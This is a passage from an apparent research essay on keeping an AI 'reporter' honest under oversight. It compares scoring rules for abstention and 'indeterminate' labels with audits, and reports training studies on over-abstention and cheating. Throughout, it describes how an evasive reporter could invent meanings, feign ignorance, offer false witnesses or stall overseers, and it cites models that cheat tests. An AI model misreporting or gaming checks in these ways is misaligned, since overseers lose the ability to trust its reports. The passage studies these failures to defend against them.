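A reporter could also invent a meaning to make the answers differ. Baan and colleagues found that when models were told to attribute differing groups of answers to different readings of the question, they could almost always think of such readings. If the robber walked in with a stolen key, an evasive reporter might propose that "anyone" means "anyone without a key", which gives "no". Overseers can reject that meaning as inadmissible. Even if they miss it, the table must still include the ordinary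 meaning, for which the answer is "yes", so the reporter can hide the robbery only by lying or by leaving that meaning out. Overseers should therefore check the list for missing meanings as well as strange ones.

The rule has not been tested in this form. Dutta and colleagues tried a looser method, in which the model estimates how much the user's possible meanings vary and asks for clarification if they vary enough. The model does not have to state an answer for each meaning. With this method, GPT-5.4 made slightly more wrong assumptions on AmbigQA than it did with no instruction about ambiguity (0.86 per conversation against 0.81).

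### Users with no view, and users who want a particular answer

Some users have no particular meaning in mind. One of the AmbigQA questions that Tang and colleagues kept as truly ambiguous is whether a red bell pepper is a fruit or a vegetable. It is a fruit in botany and a vegetable in cooking. Asking someone who is only curious which sense they meant would be unhelpful, because the answer they want includes both.

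When the simulated user in Dutta and colleagues' tests has no preference on a point, it replies "Please proceed with your best judgment", and any reasonable assumption is then acceptable. That is sensible for their tests, which include database queries and charts. In the vault, the same reply would let the system that the overseers are trying to check choose what the question means. After the drone theft, an evasive reporter could decide that only people count and answer "no". An overseer with no preference should instead keep both answers, which the table makes possible.

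Other users need a single answer but have never settled what the word should cover. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that clarifications of subjective attributes can't be checked against any ground truth. Likewise, an overseer who says that drones count as "anyone" is deciding how to use the word, and can't be wrong about that in the way they could be wrong about whether a drone came in. The purpose of the question can again guide the choice, since a drone matters to an overseer who wants to know whether the vault is secure.

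Records should include the meaning given to the question along with the answer. A later reader may take "Nobody entered" as a finding that rules out drones. Training labels should include the meaning too. If an overseer counts drones as entrants on Monday but not on Thursday, the two labels will contradict each other unless their meanings are attached.

The rule makes it easier for a user with a stake in the result to choose the meaning that suits them. A security manager who must report every break-in can see in the table that "only people count" gives "no", and choose that meaning. Holders of "Yes" shares in the suit market would presumably have chosen the technical definition of a suit. In the SmartVault, an overseer under pressure to approve plans might pick whichever meaning lets each plan through. A plan would then pass if it succeeded on any admissible reading, and the search procedure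 would favour plans that succeed only on the loosest one.

Overseers could reduce the temptation by hiding the answers until the user has chosen. The reporter would send its table to a simple program, which would compare the answers and allow or refuse the request. The user would choose from the list of meanings and then see the whole table. The manager would know that the answers differ but not which meaning gives which answer.

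With simple questions, that is easy to guess, since a narrower meaning of "anyone" can only make "no" more likely. It would be safer for the panel that approves readings in advance to choose. Either way, the full table should stay in the record, so that anyone who reads the manager's "no" can also see the drone.

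## How the four designs fare against a reporter that evades hard questions

A record that lists every meaning with its answer, like the one that shows the drone, is useful only if the reporter gives answers to list. How often it answers depends partly on what it loses by not answering. Several research groups have tested or trained language models under scoring rules that give a fixed number of points for not answering, and their results show how models behave when they can always decline.

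### Fixed scores for not answering

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. They propose stating a confidence target *t* with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

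*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence *q* is greater than the target *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a target of 0.9, a model that is 80% sure should decline, because it would lose 1 point on average by answering.

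That is reasonable behaviour if the model declines by saying "I don't know". But if a reporter has a no-fact label that also earns 0 points, it should still avoid answering at 80% confidence. It would then score the same whether it chose "I don't know", which is accurate, or the no-fact label, which is not.

Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme leaves such cases out. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, a reply about mobile phones may be wrong in a way that the question alone does not reveal. They also call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete, since a model can hedge or ask a question instead. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates four things that researchers call abstention: a function from computability theory, declining because of low confidence, refusing for safety reasons, and giving a partial answer. None of the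 four is a report that the question has no answer, and Ravikumar's proposal for scoring benchmarks covers only low confidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives partial credit for imprecise answers. No answer scores 0, a wrong answer scores −1, and a correct answer scores up to 1, depending on how far it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, the exact day scores 1, the year about 0.54 and the century about 0.18. A model that is certain Einstein was born in 1879 should therefore give a full date only if it is at least 77% sure of the day. This scoring rewards useful replies such as "around two-thirds full", but it also lets a reporter evade a hard question by giving a vague answer, which earns a small score at little risk.

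A fixed score for not answering also lets a model do fairly well by never answering. Ravikumar cites a public index with a penalty of 1 on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have matched or beaten the other 33.

### What training on these scores did

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward *r* for "I don't know". If *q* is the probability of a correct answer, answering has the higher expected reward when 2*q* − 1 is greater than *r*, which gives the second column below.

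| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen (4 billion parameters) abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Training worked roughly as intended on Qwen. At a reward of 0.3, it was right on about 82% of the questions it answered, compared with 67.5% before training, when it had to answer them all. Granite answered no questions at the same reward, though it had got 46.8% right before training, presumably with high confidence on some. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

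Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse and studied its cause in *Abstention as an Action*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, then tested it on 500 new questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model went on answering the easy ones. So the penalties on hard questions had taught it to decline in general.

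According to their analysis, developers could miss this because the average reward rises as the model stops answering. If answering everything scores below zero on average, declining everything scores higher. A single larger model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering just as quickly and started again only after more than 6,000 steps.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar result with grade-school mathematics. Their model got 70.1% of its answers right before this training, so with a penalty for wrong answers above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, answering everything would score below zero on average. At four times that penalty, the trained model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including ones it could solve eight times out of eight. A penalty of that size should discourage only answers with less than about 90% confidence.

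The training algorithm is partly responsible. Many of these studies used GRPO, which samples several replies to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions score best in those groups, so the algorithm reinforces them before the model has found any correct answers.

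Standard GRPO also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division produces the same update whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, say this is why an earlier attempt to train on Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets had almost no effect. They removed the division and shrank the largest penalties. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 then increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The target therefore did control the model's behavior, though 81% accuracy is well short of a 90% target.

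These schemes can work. *TruthRL* (2025) used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 so that abstaining would score higher than a wrong guess, and Che and colleagues accept that it reduced false answers without an uncontrolled rise in refusals. But when Peng and colleagues applied the same method to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the model refused 18.6% of problems and its accuracy fell below the baseline.

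Ellinger and Groh used their score only for testing. They trained each model to give the most precise answer on which at least 16 of 20 sampled replies agreed, or to say "I don't know" if there was no such answer. On dates, the smallest model's average score rose from −0.74 to 0.03. The largest model improved on dates but got slightly worse on places. On other topics it often replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. This accounted for 916 of the 1,103 cases where an automatic judge preferred the original reply.

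### When calling a question indeterminate pays

Suppose a reporter gives a probability *r* that the answer is "yes", and the overseers later learn the answer. Under squared-error loss, the reporter loses (1 − *r*)² if the answer is "yes" and *r*² if it is "no". A reporter with a well-founded belief *q* does best by reporting *q* itself, and its expected loss is then

*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*)

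The loss is close to zero when the reporter is nearly certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *q* is one half. If the label "indeterminate" has a fixed loss *c* on every question, it gives a lower loss than an honest answer whenever *q*(1 − *q*) is greater than *c*.

| Cost of the label, *c* | Beliefs at which the label is cheaper than an answer |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | between 1% and 99% |
| 0.05 | between 5% and 95% |
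| 0.10 | between 11% and 89% |
| 0.16 | between 20% and 80% |
| 0.25 | none |

ARC's forgiving loss does not penalize the reporter for using the label on questions that overseers cannot judge.

A penalty of 0.25 for using the label would remove the incentive to evade hard questions, but it would also remove the incentive to use the label truthfully. If human labellers split evenly over whether the rebuilt diamond is the same one, the reporter loses 0.25 whether it outputs 50% or uses the label. If 98% of them say "the same", it loses only about 0.02 by agreeing with them, so it will do that even when the penalty is 0.05.

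Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments involve a similar choice between a safe output and a risky one. A model examines a computer program and can either call it correct, which earns a reward *b* without any check, or call it buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which earns *r* if a checker confirms the failure. When the program is faulty and the model finds such an input with probability *p*, reporting a bug has the higher expected reward if *pr* is greater than *b*. They tested this threshold on code, logic puzzles and the mathematics problems. No run above it ended with a model that nearly always chose the safe output, but most runs below it did, unless the model became better at the risky option quickly enough.

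The reporter's bare label is the safe output, and a definite answer is the risky one. This suggests that overseers should reward definite answers generously, but the reward can be too large. When reporting a bug earned three times as much reward on average as the safe output, Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after training, down from 80% and 74%. A reporter rewarded in the same way would probably start giving definite answers about rebuilt diamonds.

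### Scoring "indeterminate" as an outcome

Overseers could avoid choosing a fixed penalty by treating "indeterminate" as a third possible outcome. The reporter gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "indeterminate" that add up to 1. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the actual result, which is 1 for the correct outcome and 0 for the other two. If the reporter is 80% sure that the answer to a clear question is "yes", an honest report of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has an expected loss of 0.32. Evading the question by putting everything on "indeterminate" gives a loss of 2, whichever answer is right.

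This depends on somebody finding out that the question was clear. If the overseers can't work out the answer and record the outcome as "indeterminate", the evasive report loses nothing and the honest one loses 1.68. If they record "indeterminate" for some share of hard but clear questions, the reporter does best by predicting how often they will do so, which makes it a simulator of the overseers. If they don't score unresolved questions, the reporter can give any output for them without loss.

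Peng and colleagues could use a third outcome because they knew which of their problems were unsolvable. They gave 1 point for a correct solution or a correct "unsolvable" label, 0 for a wrong solution, and −0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Under these rewards, a model with an 80% chance of solving a problem if it is solvable should use the label only when it thinks the problem is at least 57% likely to be unsolvable.

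They also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the penalty for false labels on solvable problems alone. It then detected 4.2% of unsolvable problems, compared with 68.8% after the same training without the penalty. A reporter penalized for false labels and trained only on clear questions could likewise stop using the label where it is needed. The penalty did little harm when the training set included unsolvable problems. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 62.6% of solvable problems instead of 60.6%, and detected 81.5% of unsolvable ones instead of 84.8%.

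### One hundred questions

An invented example shows how much the choice of design matters. Overseers ask a reporter 100 questions, and the label costs 0.05.

- 60 are easy clear questions, on which the reporter's belief in the right answer is 0.98.
- 25 are hard clear questions, on which its belief is 0.8.
- 15 are indeterminate, and human labellers split evenly over them.

Answering an easy question gives an average loss of 0.0196, so the reporter answers all 60. Answering a hard one gives a loss of 0.16, so a reporter that minimises its loss uses the label for all 25. It also uses the label for the 15 indeterminate questions, because a guess there would give a loss of 0.25.

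| | Loss on 60 easy questions | Loss on 25 hard questions | Loss on 15 indeterminate questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter that answers every clear question | 1.18 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 5.93 |
| Reporter that minimises its loss | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

With a bare no-fact label, the evasive reporter therefore uses the label 40 times, is right 15 times (37.5%), and scores much better than the truthful reporter. A third truth value gives the same counts, but the 25 evasions are harder to call false because "neither" can also mean that the model has too little evidence.

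Now suppose the label counts only with a witness, and the reporter must otherwise answer. The judges accept all 15 genuine witnesses and one false witness in five. The reporter offers a false witness on all 25 hard questions and the judges accept five, so it uses the label 20 times and is right 15 times (75%). Evading saves it only 0.55, compared with 2.75 under a bare label.

The overseers can remove this advantage by adding a small penalty for each rejected witness. An attempt on a hard question succeeds one time in five and lowers the reporter's loss by 0.11 when it does, so a penalty of 0.0275 cancels the expected gain. The penalty would rarely deter a truthful reporter from offering a witness. On an indeterminate question, where a guess gives a loss of 0.25, offering one is worthwhile as long as the judges accept more than about one in eight.

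The assumption that judges accept only one false witness in five may be optimistic. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles show that models learn to satisfy a checker. In one setting, the share of attempts that passed rose from 77% to between 86% and 87% during training. The checker there was exact, so passing meant being right, but a reporter trained against human judges would learn which invented readings the judges find convincing. If the judges came to accept half of the false witnesses, the reporter would use the label about 27 or 28 times and be right 15 times (55%).

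How often the label is right also depends on the mix of questions. If only five of the 100 questions were indeterminate and 35 were hard, a bare label would be right five times out of 40. With a witness requirement and one false witness in five accepted, it would be right five times out of 12.

Asking for disambiguation lowers the reporter's average penalty only if the overseer sometimes gives up instead of replying and scoring the answer. If each request carries a penalty of 0.05 and the overseer gives up on a share *g* of them, the average penalty for asking about a hard question is 0.05 + (1 − *g*) × 0.16. This is less than the 0.16 for answering directly only if *g* is above about 31%. If requests carry no penalty, asking lowers the reporter's average penalty if the overseer gives up on any of them.

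The rule from the previous section, that a reporter may ask only if its listed answers differ, makes stalling even harder. To ask about a hard but clear question, the reporter has to invent a meaning that changes the answer. With the same judges, it succeeds five times, so 15 of its 20 requests are justified. If the overseers also score the answer listed under the ordinary meaning, the reporter gains nothing from those five successes.

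### Audits with a penalty

Overseers can also check a share *a* of the labels and add a penalty *L* for each one on a question that turns out to be clear. The average penalty for using the label on a hard question is then 0.05 + *aL*, compared with 0.16 for an answer. Evasion has no advantage once *aL* reaches 0.11. Overseers who check one label in four need an *L* of at least 0.44, and those who check one in ten need at least 1.1.

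This threshold depends on how sure the reporter is. If it is only 50% sure, the penalty for answering is 0.25, so *aL* has to reach 0.20. At that level, the reporter gains nothing by evading any clear question.

Unless the overseers check every label, the penalty for a caught evasion must be larger than what the reporter gained by it. If a caught label loses 0.16, as an answer would have, evasion still loses less on average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found this when they trained models on programming problems. A weak check accepted any program that passed some tests, and the models had learned to cheat by supplying their own tests. A stronger check, which took more resources to run, caught the cheats. Lowering a caught cheat's reward to that of an ordinary failure only removed the encouragement to cheat, whereas a lower reward discouraged it.

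The size of the audit also mattered. An accepted cheat earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. The researchers checked a third of the accepted programs. When they chose these at random, cheating rose from about a quarter of all programs to between 46% and 56% late in training. This was probably because a cheat still earned about 1.5 on average when a third of cheats were caught. Random checks would have had to cover half of the accepted programs to bring that average down to the 0.5 earned by an honest failure.

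Li and colleagues got much better results by choosing which programs to check. They sampled 16 programs for each problem and first checked the problems on which the fewest programs had passed. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, with about half as many checks. GRPO compares each reply with the others for the same problem, so a cheating program gains most when few others pass. Overseers could similarly sample many replies to each question and first investigate the questions that only a few replies call indeterminate.

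All of this assumes that the auditors can tell when a label is false. Li and colleagues assume that their stronger check is reliable. The equivalent check on a reporter would have to establish that a hard question was clear, but the overseers may be able to establish this only for easy questions. In the example, the reporter never uses the label on the 60 easy questions, so an audit limited to them would find no false labels. For the 25 hard questions, *a* would be zero, so no penalty, however large, would make a difference.

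There are a few ways to check some of the hard questions:

- Some questions are clear whatever happened in the vault, such as whether the stone on the pedestal is made of glass. Overseers can reject a no-fact label there without knowing the answer. If ten of the 25 hard questions were of this kind, a bare label would be right 15 times out of 30.
- Some hard questions get an answer later, when a jeweller examines the stone or the thief confesses. If this happens to one hard question in ten and the overseers follow up every case, the penalty has to be at least 1.1.
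- One team can stage thefts that the overseers who question the reporter know nothing about. The team knows what happened, so it can grade the labels.

Each method works only if the reporter cannot tell which questions people will be able to check. Staged thefts also cover only the tricks people can think of, and a search procedure may find others.

### Feigned ignorance

Under all four designs, a reporter can evade a hard question without calling it indeterminate, by outputting 50% or "I don't know" when it has information that would support an answer. "Neither" already covers ignorance, and a design with a no-fact label usually also offers a separate "I don't know". A reporter that answers separately for each reading can output 50% on all of them. One that has to list its answers before asking what a question means can list "don't know" under every meaning.

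Feigned ignorance costs the reporter something only if the overseers score its answers. With a belief *q*, a reported probability *r* has an expected loss of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

Under a squared-error penalty, a reporter that is 80% sure but outputs 50% expects to lose 0.25, instead of the 0.16 it would expect from outputting 80%. If the overseers never learn the answer, they can't penalize either output. Truthful reporting then depends on habits the reporter acquired from questions that could be scored.

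The penalty also disappears if "I don't know" carries a fixed loss. With a loss of 0.05, the reporter could use it on all 25 hard questions and reduce its total loss by exactly as much as it did with the no-fact label. Che and colleagues propose removing the option during training. Their model has to answer every question and state its confidence, and the developers decide afterwards how much confidence to require. In their tests on the smaller model, the share of questions answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. This works well for "I don't know" but doesn't replace the no-fact label, because 50% confidence in "the same diamond" could mean either that the reporter doesn't know or that the question has no answer.

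Squared-error loss alone can reward a reporter for pretending not to know when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a reporter would name the right thief 40% of the time. If it gives its best answer and states 40% confidence, its expected loss is 0.24. If it deliberately names the wrong person and states 0% confidence, its loss is zero. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for correct answers, which must carry more weight than the squared-error term.

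The model's internal state might show that it is feigning ignorance. Bottman and Oblomkov trained linear probes on a model before reinforcement learning taught it to give false answers about logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In ten models that had learned to answer falsely, the same probe still ranked a puzzle whose conclusion follows above one whose conclusion does not 92% to 99% of the time. But the probe's scores had shifted, so with the original cut-off it mislabelled 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion doesn't follow. The information was still there, but resetting the cut-off requires some puzzles with known answers. For a reporter, it would require questions with known answers that resemble the hard ones.

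### The four designs compared

The counts in the table come from the 100-question example, with judges who accept one false witness or invented meaning in five.

| Design | What it separates | How a reporter can game it | What overseers can check | Uses, and how many are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third truth value | Statements with a clear answer from all others, without separating ignorance from indeterminacy | Output "neither" for any hard question | Whether the reporter does better than chance when it has to answer | 40, of which 15 |
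| No-fact label | "No answer" from "I don't know", if the reporter uses both truthfully | Label hard clear questions whenever the label costs less than an answer | A sample of labels, with a penalty for false ones, where somebody can establish that the question was clear | 40, of which 15 |
| An answer for each precisification | Doubt about the words from doubt about the facts, even in the same question | Invent a reading that judges accept, or give a false answer within a reading | Whether each reading is admissible, without knowing the facts, and some of the answers within readings | 20, of which 15 |
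| Request for disambiguation, with answers listed in advance | Questions whose answer depends on the intended meaning from those where it does not | Invent or omit meanings, or keep asking until the overseer gives up | Whether the listed answers differ, whether the ordinary meaning is on the list, and whether its answer is right | 20, of which 15 |
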